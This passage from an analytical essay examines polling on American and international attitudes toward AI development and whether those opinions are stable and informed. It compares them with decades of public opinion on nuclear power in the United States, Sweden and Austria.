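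Jones's daily survey dates the crossover more precisely. Since December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, average support for AI development has been higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Jones suggests that people may like a powerful new technology better when their own party is in government. He also wonders whether Elon Musk's growing association with AI put Democrats off. His data can't show which explanation is right, but the timing suggests that people were responding partly to politics.

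Trust in the government's handling of AI divides the parties in a similar way. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats, 54 percent, trusted the European Union to do so. In a February 2026 Pew survey, Democrats were again less confident than Republicans in the US government's ability to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes this as a reversal of the earlier pattern.

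The gap between the parties looks wider in some recent polls. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a September 2026 poll for *The Economist*, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". That 24-point gap compares with seven points on Pew's question in June. The parties may have moved further apart over the summer, but the two polls asked different questions, and only a repeat of Pew's would show whether they did.

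Neither party has gained much public trust on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, conducted from September 24 to 28, 2026. In the poll, 23 percent trusted the Democratic Party to do the better job on AI and 21 percent trusted the Republican Party, while 39 percent said neither could be trusted to do a good job. Only 31 percent approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. A voter who wants slower development and trusts neither party has no obvious way to vote for it. People seem more willing to trust scientists. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, international scientific organizations were among the top choices, and the companies came fourth.

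### Too fast, but not to be stopped

The same AP-NORC poll found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was too slow. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that another 27 percent thought the pace was about right. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) thought it was too fast.

Pew had asked much the same question seven months earlier. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 percent of 5,119 adults chose "too quickly," 19 percent "about the right pace" and 2 percent "too slowly." The question was part of the survey for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew's 63 percent is close to the 64 percent AP-NORC found in September, after a summer of AI incidents and calls for restraint, but the two figures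 are hard to compare. In Pew's survey, 16 percent said they weren't sure, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three definite answers. If Pew's undecided respondents had split like the rest, about 75 percent would have said "too quickly," and September's 64 percent would look like a fall. An *Economist*/YouGov poll taken between the two found 71 percent saying "too fast," according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). These three polls, each from a different pollster, suggest that a clear majority has thought AI is moving too fast throughout 2026, but they don't show whether that majority is growing.

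In the summer of 2025, the survey company Verasight asked people about a proposal by some experts to temporarily pause AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67 percent of respondents supported the pause and 16 percent opposed it, with 36 percent of all respondents strongly in favor. The question mentioned experts who supported the idea but none who opposed it, and it didn't mention that China might continue development.

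The Future of Life Institute campaigns for restrictions on superintelligence, so its poll that autumn needs more caution. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, 64 percent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and only 5 percent wanted development as quickly as possible. The institute first gave respondents short explanations of terms such as "superhuman AI," which made their answers better informed but let the sponsor choose the information. Verasight, which doesn't campaign on AI, found about the same support for a pause, which makes the institute's figure more credible. However, both questions tied the pause to something few people would oppose, such as proof of safety.

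| Poll | Dates | Adults polled | Sponsor | Main result on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | July 30–August 4, 2025 | 1,509 | Verasight | 67% for a temporary pause |
| Future of Life Institute | September 29–October 5, 2025 | 2,000 | Future of Life Institute | 64% for an immediate pause |
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23, 2026 | 5,119 | Pew Research Center | 63% "too quickly" |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | September 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 | Associated Press and NORC | 64% "too fast" |

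CBS News published a poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on September 18, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown. Its headline finding was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This helps explain why Jones's average respondent in May 2026 still leaned slightly toward further development, while nearly two-thirds of Americans told other pollsters that it was going too fast. A temporary pause falls somewhere between slowing and stopping, and people who favor one may disagree about how long it should last.

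### The view from other countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI in the countries Pew has surveyed. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that across 25 countries surveyed that spring, a median of 34 percent of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 42 percent felt both equally and 16 percent were more excited. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at about 50 percent. It was lowest in South Korea, at 16 percent, and India, at 19 percent, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Pew asked the same question everywhere, so wording alone does not explain these gaps, though translation and local habits of answering surveys may account for some of them.

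Two larger surveys published within a week of each other in September 2026 seemed to disagree because Pew's headline was about jobs and Gallup's was about feelings. Pew polled more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported that awareness of AI was growing, as was concern in some places. Gallup also covered 37 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found that optimism outweighed concern, though worry was high in the West, and *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 countries. These findings can both be true, since someone might enjoy using AI and still expect it to make work harder to find.

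People in poorer countries are often more hopeful about AI. In a multi-country poll that GZERO Media (2026) described in June, Nigeria had the largest surplus of people expecting AI to be good for society, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Pew found concern especially widespread in high-income countries, where people are also more likely to expect job losses, according to *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them* (Southern, 2026). National income can't be the whole explanation, since South Korea is rich and its people are relaxed about AI. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyzed a 2024 survey that asked identical questions in 29 countries about job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery. People in the Philippines, which is much poorer than South Korea, were the most worried about all three. The paper also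 found that differences between countries explained only about 5 to 7 percent of the variation in people's answers, with the rest being between people living in the same country.

China matters most to any international slowdown, and its people seem to be among the most enthusiastic about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos polls online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and educated than the country as a whole. Some may also be reluctant to criticize a technology that their government promotes. Pew's 25-country survey did not include China, so it has no Chinese figure to compare with America's 50 percent.

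People in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka trust China more than the United States to regulate AI, according to Pew's 37-country survey, reported in The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). If most Americans wanted to slow AI development, that would give Congress a reason to act, but it would not show that people in those countries want the same thing.

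## Are people's opinions about AI informed and stable?

Nearly two-thirds of Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. Whether this counts as the public's judgment depends partly on whether the same people would give the same answer next month, or after hearing a good argument on the other side. Political scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s, and their early findings cast doubt on how informed and stable voters' opinions were.

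### Made-up answers and mixed feelings

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) drew on a survey that asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides between interviews. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the debate that followed, puts the correlation between people's answers two years apart at only 0.3 to 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their position, and 0 would mean that people's first answers didn't help predict their second.

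Converse doubted that people had simply changed their minds. The national totals hardly moved, so changes in one direction would have had to cancel out changes in the other almost exactly. Answers four years apart also matched about as well as answers two years apart, but if people were really changing their minds, the match should have weakened over time. He concluded that much of the public had no view on many issues and picked an answer more or less at random, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Political scientists call these answers non-attitudes.

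His model divided people into those with a fixed view and those who guess. If it was right, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, so their answers in 1958 and 1960 should have been unrelated. The data fitted this prediction almost perfectly on a question about electric power and housing. The fit was looser on the other questions, but a small amount of real opinion change could explain the difference.

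Other researchers blamed the questions, including Christopher Achen, who argued in 1975 that most people's underlying attitudes were stable and that vague wording made their answers vary. Smith thinks both sides drew too sharp a distinction, since people can have weak or half-formed views as well as firm ones or none. But he finds plenty of signs that people invent answers. When a question explicitly offers "don't know," the share choosing it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1970s Gallup poll, 96 percent of Americans had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget, but a quarter didn't know whether it was balanced.

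John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a third explanation. *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987) used interviews with 457 Americans, 360 of whom took part again about a month later. Interviewers asked what came to mind about issues such as government services and a guaranteed standard of living. Most people had plenty to say, on average about four comments per issue, but over the two interviews about two-thirds gave at least one reason on each side.

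Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, propose that people carry around a mix of reasons for leaning one way or the other, and answer a pollster from whichever ones come to mind at that moment. A man who has just used a chatbot to sort out his taxes may tell a pollster that AI does more good than harm. A week later, after his sister loses her job to a chatbot, he may give the opposite answer. He would be answering sincerely both times, but without a settled opinion.

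Zaller developed a fuller version of the model in a 1992 book, in which people pick up many of their considerations from politicians, experts and the media. If those sources change their message, the public's answers will change too, even if nobody has thought any harder about the issue. Zaller later judged that the model was still sound but that he had underestimated opinions that elites can't easily shape and that people may struggle to explain to a pollster. A parent's unease about a child who confides in a chatbot might be one of these.

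### Five tests of a mature opinion

This research suggests five ways to tell whether someone has a mature opinion about AI:

1. The person gives the same answer on different occasions, unless they have learned something in between.
2. The answer survives a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone.
3. It survives good counterarguments.
4. It fits the person's related views, and the person accepts what it would cost.
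5. It is tied to knowledge, so that the person knows the basic facts and learning more wouldn't easily overturn it.

Drift is a change in opinion that fails these tests. Suppose support for a pause rises by ten points. If the new supporters still favor a pause six months later, even when a pollster mentions that it could delay new medicines, public opinion has matured. If the rise came while a frightening story led the news, and half of the new supporters have returned to their old view six months later, opinion has drifted. People with mature opinions can still change them if they have a reason.

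### What a steady average can hide

Average opinion can stay nearly the same while many individuals change their minds. Pew's figure for concern about AI rose by only two points between 2025 and 2026. Pew would have found the same rise if 2 percent of Americans had become worried and nobody else had changed, or if 22 percent had become worried and 20 percent had stopped worrying. Polls that question new people each time can't distinguish between these cases. Even Jones's daily survey can't, because it has new respondents every day, according to eWeek.

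A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose a pollster asks the same people twice whether they support a pause, and they can only answer yes or no. A share *s* of them always answer alike, and the rest toss a coin each time. The coin-tossers repeat their earlier answer half the time by luck, so the share of people who give the same answer twice is

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2.

If 80 percent answer alike, *s* must be 60 percent. The other 40 percent are answering at random, and half of them, or 20 percent of the whole sample, will say yes. If the poll finds 67 percent support, as Verasight did for a temporary pause in 2025, only 47 percent are settled supporters, and the majority depends on people who are guessing.

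However, only 13 percent in this example are settled opponents, so people with a real view favor the pause by more than three to one. The poll shows only two to one because people who answer at random pull every result toward 50–50. A poll can therefore exaggerate how many firm supporters a pause has and understate its lead among people who have made up their minds.

### Do the same people give the same answers?

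To apply the first test, researchers have to interview the same people more than once. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,241 American adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports that their views of AI in general hardly changed. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years went from 42 percent to 39 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

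Individuals were less steady than that. In the survey's full results, the correlation between people's two answers about AI's impact was 0.64, compared with about 0.55 in the coin-tossing example, so Annenberg's respondents look a little steadier than the imaginary ones. The comparison is rough because Annenberg's respondents had five answers to choose from, and moving from "somewhat negative" to "very negative" counts as a change. The correlation also covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, apparently because it leaves out anyone who wasn't sure, which probably makes opinion look firmer than it is.

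Still, 0.64 is better than it sounds. Annenberg also asked how often people had used AI in the past month, and even those answers had a correlation of only 0.66. Some people's use really had changed, and others probably misremembered or weren't sure whether to call it "a few times" or "many times." People's answers about the next decade were almost as consistent as their reports of their own habits, which is fairly good. Converse's correlations were lower, but his interviews were two years apart instead of about four months.

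The one large change in Annenberg's survey was in opposition to new data centers in people's own area, which rose from 49 to 61 percent. Random answers would have left the average unchanged, so many people must have changed their minds. They did so in a year when protests spread and New York and Texas stopped issuing permits for large data centers. Some may have learned about the effects on water and electricity bills, while others may have adopted a view that was becoming popular. Annenberg's questions can't separate these two explanations.

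A Dutch study similarly found that average opinion changed little and that individuals' opinions were moderately stable. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) followed a panel through 2023, when most Dutch people first heard of ChatGPT. Average ratings of ChatGPT stayed between 3.3 and 3.6 on a seven-point scale from making society worse to making it better. People's earlier answers predicted their later ones fairly well on whether ChatGPT would be good or bad for society (a standardized coefficient of 0.75, where 1 is the maximum in practice) and less well on how large its effect would be (0.51).

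Dubèl and colleagues also compared people's opinions with the news coverage in the outlets they usually read. Coverage helped people find out that ChatGPT existed, but the researchers found no sign that the tone of the coverage affected what people thought of it. This counts against the idea that people simply absorb whatever the media tell them, although the researchers knew only which outlets people used, not which articles they read.

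So opinion about AI partly passes the first test. Converse needed a third interview because two aren't enough to tell guessing from a real change of mind. Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues surveyed an American sample in six waves from September 2024 to July 2025 for *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, which would be enough to repeat Converse's test. They were still analyzing the data in January 2026.

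### Rewording the question

Support for a pause holds up reasonably well when pollsters change the wording. In April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, YouGov tried three versions of the question and found 58 to 61 percent in favor. Elsey and Moss then asked 2,444 Americans a more neutral version for *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023). One of YouGov's versions had mentioned more than 1,000 technology leaders who signed the letter, while Elsey and Moss wrote only that "some" had and added that others disagreed. Support fell to 51 percent and opposition rose to 25 percent, but supporters still outnumbered opponents two to one.

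People's overall judgments of AI are much more fragile. Elsey and Moss found that 48 percent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, but Monmouth University had found only 9 percent about two months earlier. Opinion can hardly have changed that much in two months. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves," which may have made people think of hostile robots. Also, 46 percent of its respondents chose the middle answer, compared with 19 percent of Elsey and Moss's.

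People can also answer the same question differently because they have different things in mind. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes an October 2025 survey of 500 American adults, in which half agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks and a fifth disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of. Among those who had thought only about AI's effects on individuals, such as saving time at work, 62 percent saw more benefits and 10 percent saw more drawbacks. Among the other 36 percent of respondents, who had also considered its effects on society, 31 percent saw more benefits and 39 percent saw more drawbacks.

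This is close to what Zaller and Feldman would predict. If a news story reminds the first group of job losses, some might change their answer without learning anything new. But Second Raven asked for people's reasons only after they had answered, and people who already dislike AI may be more inclined to think about society. An experiment in which half the respondents were told to think about society and half about themselves would show how much the reminder matters.

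Some opinions therefore do better on the second test than others. Answers to "Should companies pause?" change less when the question is reworded than answers to "Is AI good or bad?", probably because "AI" covers many more things than a pause does. Polls about specific measures would give legislators better guidance than polls about AI in general.

### Hearing the other side

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some participants read one of three invented political statements: an optimistic one that promised higher productivity and new jobs, a pessimistic one that predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, or a balanced one that combined the two. A control group read nothing. All participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation.

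In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. So whichever statement people read, a clear majority, between about 61 and 71 percent, wanted intervention. This is good evidence that the demand for intervention is stable, but not that people support a slowdown. Politicians can also intervene to promote AI, and the balanced statement included promises both to promote it and to protect workers.

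The statements had a larger effect on people's reasons than on their conclusions. After reading the pessimistic statement, people were 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their view. Many seem to have kept their position and justified it with the argument that came to mind most easily, which is consistent with the top-of-the-head model.

Opinions about extinction look much less firm. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls in which about 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, before and after reading an argument for worrying about it. When the argument came with a list of counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. In the largest poll, which left out the counterarguments, 20 percent raised their estimate and 15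 percent lowered it.

There is nothing wrong with changing your mind when you first hear an objection, but people with considered opinions would already have met the main objections, and few of these respondents seem to have done so. Some of their answers are hard to make sense of. One respondent rated an argument four out of five for persuasiveness and then cut the estimated risk from 26 percent to zero. AI Impacts also tested a dummy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people found it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. Respondents also gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons showing ranges. The project was small and scrappy, as AI Impacts says, but careful respondents wouldn't have been so easily swayed by the format of the question.

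*AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), on the blog Slate Star Codex, reported that essays about the dangers of AI raised readers' concern and that about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. So people whose opinions pass the first test for a month haven't necessarily weighed both sides, since they may just remember the only side they heard.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Warnings about extinction had the least, in every demographic group. To build public demand for stronger rules, the paper recommends starting with the everyday worries. That may be good advice for a campaign, but if campaigners follow it, support for restricting frontier AI could grow because people are worried about teenagers and chatbots, while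 hardly anyone has considered whether companies should build superintelligence.

Support for some kind of government action does well on the third test, and estimates of catastrophic risk do badly. Support for a pause has barely been tested this way. The 2023 polls mentioned at most that some technology leaders disagreed, and did not include the best case against a pause.

### Related views and hidden costs

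People's opinions about AI are somewhat consistent with each other, which they wouldn't be if people were just guessing. Elsey and Moss found that Americans who worried more about AI, expected more harm from it or thought it more likely to cause extinction were also more likely to support a pause.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* cites an earlier survey in which 59 percent of Americans agreed with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But 72 percent told Elsey and Moss that they worried about AI only a little or not at all, and just 4 percent named it as the most likely cause of human extinction. These answers are compatible, but they suggest that many people who agreed with the statement didn't feel strongly about it.

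People's opinions about AI are more clearly ambivalent than contradictory. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. About 59 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should never be crossed, and 61 percent supported research involving AI. These add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have held both views. Some of them may want research to find out where the boundaries are, and others may not have noticed the tension.

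Coherent views about AI can also come from a person's general outlook rather than from thought about AI. *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times and found that those who trusted political institutions more, especially the European Union, were consistently more positive about AI. A person who trusts institutions may give steady and coherent answers about AI for years without knowing much about it.

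Accepting the drawbacks is the harder part of the fourth test, and polls about AI seldom include any. Battiston and colleagues included a very small one, the effort of signing a petition. Almost 43 percent of their respondents said they intended to sign one about AI and automation, but when the survey gave them a link to it on Change.org, only about 3 percent of the sample signed. This doesn't prove that the other 40 percent were insincere, since many people with firm opinions don't bother with online petitions. But people who won't make a few clicks to support their opinion may also be unwilling to accept a larger drawback of slowing AI, such as waiting another year for a better cancer drug.

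A slowdown could delay new medical treatments. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas in Annenberg's surveys where more Americans expected AI to do good than harm, by 57 to 16 percent. About two-thirds also thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but Annenberg didn't ask how long they would be willing to wait for new treatments in return for stricter rules. Until pollsters mention such delays in their questions, or the possibility that China might not slow down, we can't tell whether the majority who favor a slowdown would still support it.

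### What would a better-informed public think?

Battiston and colleagues also gave people a short quiz and rewarded correct answers. They asked whether large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, work by using prediction techniques, a predefined set of rules, or a form of intelligence that replicates how the human brain works. Only 24 percent correctly chose prediction. Random guessing would have got about a third of them right, so many people seem to have a wrong idea of how the models work rather than no idea. Choosing the brain is an understandable mistake, since engineers call these systems neural networks.

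People know more about how AI behaves. In Eom and colleagues' survey, 74 percent agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definite, and 68 percent rejected the idea that an AI with an internet connection never makes things up. But it would be more useful, in deciding on a slowdown, to know how fast AI is improving, the results of safety tests and how far behind Chinese companies are. Many people seem aware that they don't know these things. In Annenberg's survey, 30 percent of respondents weren't sure how AI would affect competition with China, which is central to the argument against slowing down.

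More time doesn't automatically bring more knowledge. *Monitor Digital Working Society* (Marcinkowski, Keller and colleagues, 2026) found that interest in AI in Germany rose during 2025 and fell slightly at the start of 2026, while people's ratings of their own knowledge had leveled off. Opinion about AI mostly fails the fifth test on basic facts, but it is less clear whether learning those facts would change anyone's mind. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of earlier surveys, found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it but can also be more concerned about certain risks.

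The political scientist Scott Althaus developed a way to estimate what a fully informed public would think. He took American election surveys from 1988 and 1992 that included factual questions about politics, and estimated statistically how opinions varied with knowledge among people alike in traits such as age, income and education. He then recalculated the results as if every respondent had the top knowledge score but was otherwise unchanged. If well-informed retired nurses favored a policy by 60 to 40, for example, he would assume that badly informed retired nurses would split the same way if they knew as much. The simulated public was less progressive than the real one on some issues and less conservative on others.

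Althaus also found, in *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality*, that the least informed people have less influence on polls than their numbers suggest. This is because they choose "no opinion" more often, and the answers they do give are more random and partly cancel out. Well-informed people tend to be richer, so polls can overstate how conservative the public is on economic questions. If the same is true of AI, polls may give extra weight to the kind of people who use it at work and own shares in the companies that make it.

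The simulation's weakness is that it assumes people who learned more would agree with informed people who share their measured traits. Informed people usually chose to become informed, and whatever led them to do so may also have shaped their opinions. A retired nurse who follows AI closely because her son works at Google might reach a different conclusion from another retired nurse who has read just as much.

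An analyst trying to simulate informed opinion about AI would find it hard to separate the effect of knowing about AI from the effect of liking it. Annenberg found that 54 percent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. The gap remained after accounting for party, age, education, income and several other traits. If the analyst treated heavy use as a sign of knowledge and simulated a country of heavy users, the share of pessimists would drop from 39 percent to around 29 percent. But people who dislike AI tend to avoid it, so using it every day might not make them less pessimistic. Heavy users also opposed new data centers in their area nearly as often as non-users did (60 percent compared with 64 percent). Deliberative polls are a more reliable way to find out what informed citizens would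 think, because they inform a group of citizens and then ask for their views.

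## What did decades of debate do to opinion on nuclear power and genetic engineering?

Most polls about AI are less than ten years old, but pollsters have asked about nuclear power for about fifty years and about genetically modified (GM) food for about thirty. Those longer records better show how a long public debate affects opinion. Views on both technologies changed a great deal, though often for reasons that had little to do with learning.

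### American opinion after three accidents

HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a 1976 poll in which 48 percent of Americans favored building more nuclear plants and 31 percent were opposed. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that, in Harris polls, supporters of new plants led opponents by 26 points before the accident and by one point shortly after it. The accident seemed to have harmed nobody's health, the story faded from the news, and by August the lead had recovered to 19 points. Opponents briefly moved ahead in the fall, when an official commission reported on the accident, but by January 1980 supporters led by 12 points.

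Support for new nuclear plants fell after the Three Mile Island accident, but views on safety hardly changed. In Harris polls, the share who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose only two points, to 30 percent, between October 1978 and the week after the accident. Many of those who stopped supporting new plants apparently still thought the existing ones were fairly safe. Much of the change in support was drift, since it fell and then partly recovered as the headlines changed.

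Opinion also depended heavily on how pollsters asked. Resources for the Future, a research organization, compared twelve questions that mentioned both new plants and safety, and found that opposition varied by 40 points with the wording. Between 67 and 75 percent of Americans approved of a moratorium until safety questions were answered, but only 21 to 26 percent would have objected to new licenses if the government insisted on better safety standards. Verasight's question about pausing AI until regulations were stronger resembles the moratorium question. Judging by the nuclear polls, many people who supported that pause might also accept continued development under strict rules if asked about that instead.

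The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, had a more lasting effect. The sociologist Eugene Rosa, who had reviewed three decades of nuclear polls with Riley Dunlap in 1994, later summarized the longest American series in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*. He describes a vast majority in favor before Three Mile Island, ambivalence after it, and firm opposition after Chernobyl that had barely changed by the time he wrote. "Vast majority" seems generous for the early years, given the 48 percent in 1976. But in March 1999, 60 percent of Americans did oppose building more plants, and 26 percent were in favor. Even when a pollster presented nuclear power as a way to deal with the pollution that causes climate change, 55 percent were against it.

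Gallup's polls from the same decade look different because Gallup asks whether people favor *using* nuclear energy. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that 57 percent favored it in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. Many Americans seem to have been content to keep the existing reactors without wanting more.

The two questions also give different impressions of how the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan affected American opinion. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Nuclear Energy* describes a spike in American opposition to new plants, but in Gallup's series, supporters outnumbered opponents from 2004 through 2015. In 2012, more than half of Democrats favored nuclear energy, which has happened only four times since 1994.

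### Energy prices and party loyalty

Support for nuclear power was at its lowest in Gallup's series in 2016, when there had been no recent accident. Common Dreams (2016) reported that support had fallen from 51 to 44 percent in a year, and from 68 to 53 percent among Republicans. Gallup suggests that cheap gas may have made people feel less need for other energy sources.

That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the recovery very well. In 2022, when gas prices were soaring, 47 percent of Americans worried a great deal about the cost and availability of energy, and they were evenly divided on nuclear power. By March 2025 only 35 percent worried that much, yet support for nuclear power had risen to 61 percent, one point short of the 2010 record. Prices may still matter to individuals, since Bisconti Research (2026), which specializes in polls about nuclear energy, found that people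 who see energy as a more serious problem are more favorable to nuclear power. But something else must also have changed, and Gallup notes that large technology companies had begun backing nuclear power to supply their AI data centers.

Party loyalty has shaped American opinion on nuclear power for decades, but its influence depends on the question. In 2025, 74 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats favored using nuclear energy. A year later, Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found a gap of only ten points on whether the country should put more emphasis on it, after a ten-point rise among Democrats since 2021. Some 53 percent of Americans still oppose a nuclear plant in their own area, fewer than the seven in ten who, according to Gallup, oppose an AI data center there.

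Swedish surveys are better for telling these causes apart. The SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg has asked about nuclear power every year since 1986. A few months after Chernobyl, 75 percent of Swedes wanted to phase it out and 12 percent wanted to use it in the long term. By 2025, 30 percent wanted to phase it out and 49 percent wanted to use it in the long term (Holmberg, Karlsson and Rönnerstrand, 2026, *Gör Sverige kärnkraftsstort igen*).

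The change wasn't steady. Support for a phase-out fell from 57 to 34 percent between 1998 and 2003, when the government was starting to close the Barsebäck plant. Some Swedes apparently liked a phase-out better in principle than in practice. After Fukushima, support for using nuclear power fell nine points in a year and kept falling until it reached 26 percent in 2017. It was still only 31 percent in 2020, then rose to 54 percent in 2022.

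In *Ännu ett energival?*, Rönnerstrand (2026) points out that electricity prices were high at the time of the 2022 election and that right-wing parties had united behind nuclear power. Holmberg and colleagues' figures for each party's supporters help separate these two factors.

| Supporters of | Wanted long-term use, 2020 | Wanted long-term use, 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates (right) | 45% | 80% | +35 |
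| Liberals (right) | 42% | 70% | +28 |
| Sweden Democrats (right) | 55% | 81% | +26 |
| Christian Democrats (right) | 49% | 71% | +22 |
| Social Democrats | 20% | 41% | +21 |
| Center Party | 23% | 43% | +20 |
| Left Party | 10% | 22% | +12 |
| Greens | 18% | 12% | −6 |

The right's campaign was probably not the only cause, because the increase was also about 20 points among Social Democrats and Center Party supporters. That suggests something affected most of the country, and electricity bills are the obvious candidate. The larger increase among Moderates looks like the effect of an elite cue, a signal from a party or public figure that people follow instead of studying the issue themselves. This calculation is rough because each survey had fewer than 2,000 respondents, which makes the figures for small parties unstable, and because people on the left also heard the right's arguments.

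Swedish opinion on nuclear power has since proved fairly stable, which is one test of maturity. Newspapers and other media mentioned nuclear power less than half as often in 2025 as in 2022, but support fell by only five points. Swedish opinion does less well on knowledge, because people's answers to a factual question about nuclear waste differ with their politics. Rönnerstrand reports that 85 percent of Swedes who place themselves clearly on the right think the country can store the waste safely for as long as it is dangerous, compared with 40 percent of those clearly on the left. Holmberg and colleagues also found that attitudes to nuclear power have become more closely linked to attitudes to refugees, especially since 2022. Many Swedes now have steady opinions on nuclear power that agree with their other opinions, but partly because they have adopted a whole set of political views together.

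### Why Austria's refusal lasted and Sweden's phase-out didn't

Austria held a referendum on nuclear power in November 1978, when its first plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, was ready to start. Voters rejected nuclear power by 50.47 to 49.53 percent, a difference of fewer than 30,000 votes, according to Zwentendorf's *The year 1978*. Parliament banned it the following month, and the ban is still in force.

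Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* shows that party tactics had a lot to do with this result, so it can't be read simply as the settled judgment of a well-informed public. In the early 1970s, more than half of the people living near the site favored the plant and most of the rest didn't care. In 1976 the government held public information evenings to reassure doubters, but opponents filled the halls and the campaign helped their movement grow. The conservative People's Party supported nuclear power in principle, but it saw a chance to damage the Social Democratic chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, and declared the safety questions unresolved. Kreisky then hinted that he might resign if he lost. Many People's Party supporters stayed at home, and Bayer thinks the decisive factor was that the party never asked its supporters to vote yes.

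Austrians then changed their minds. Polls in the early 1980s showed clear support for opening the plant, and in March 1985 the Social Democrats asked parliament for a second referendum. Parliament voted 91 to 90 in favor, but the parties had agreed to require a two-thirds majority. The Chernobyl accident happened thirteen months later, and within days leading politicians from both big parties declared Zwentendorf finished. If a few dozen more members of parliament had voted for the referendum, Austrians might well have approved the plant a year before the accident turned them firmly against it.

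Bayer concludes that Austria's anti-nuclear consensus formed mostly from the top down. Müller, in *Austria*, gives voters a larger role, arguing that the parties changed position several times in response to public opinion. In both accounts, the 1978 vote came before the consensus.

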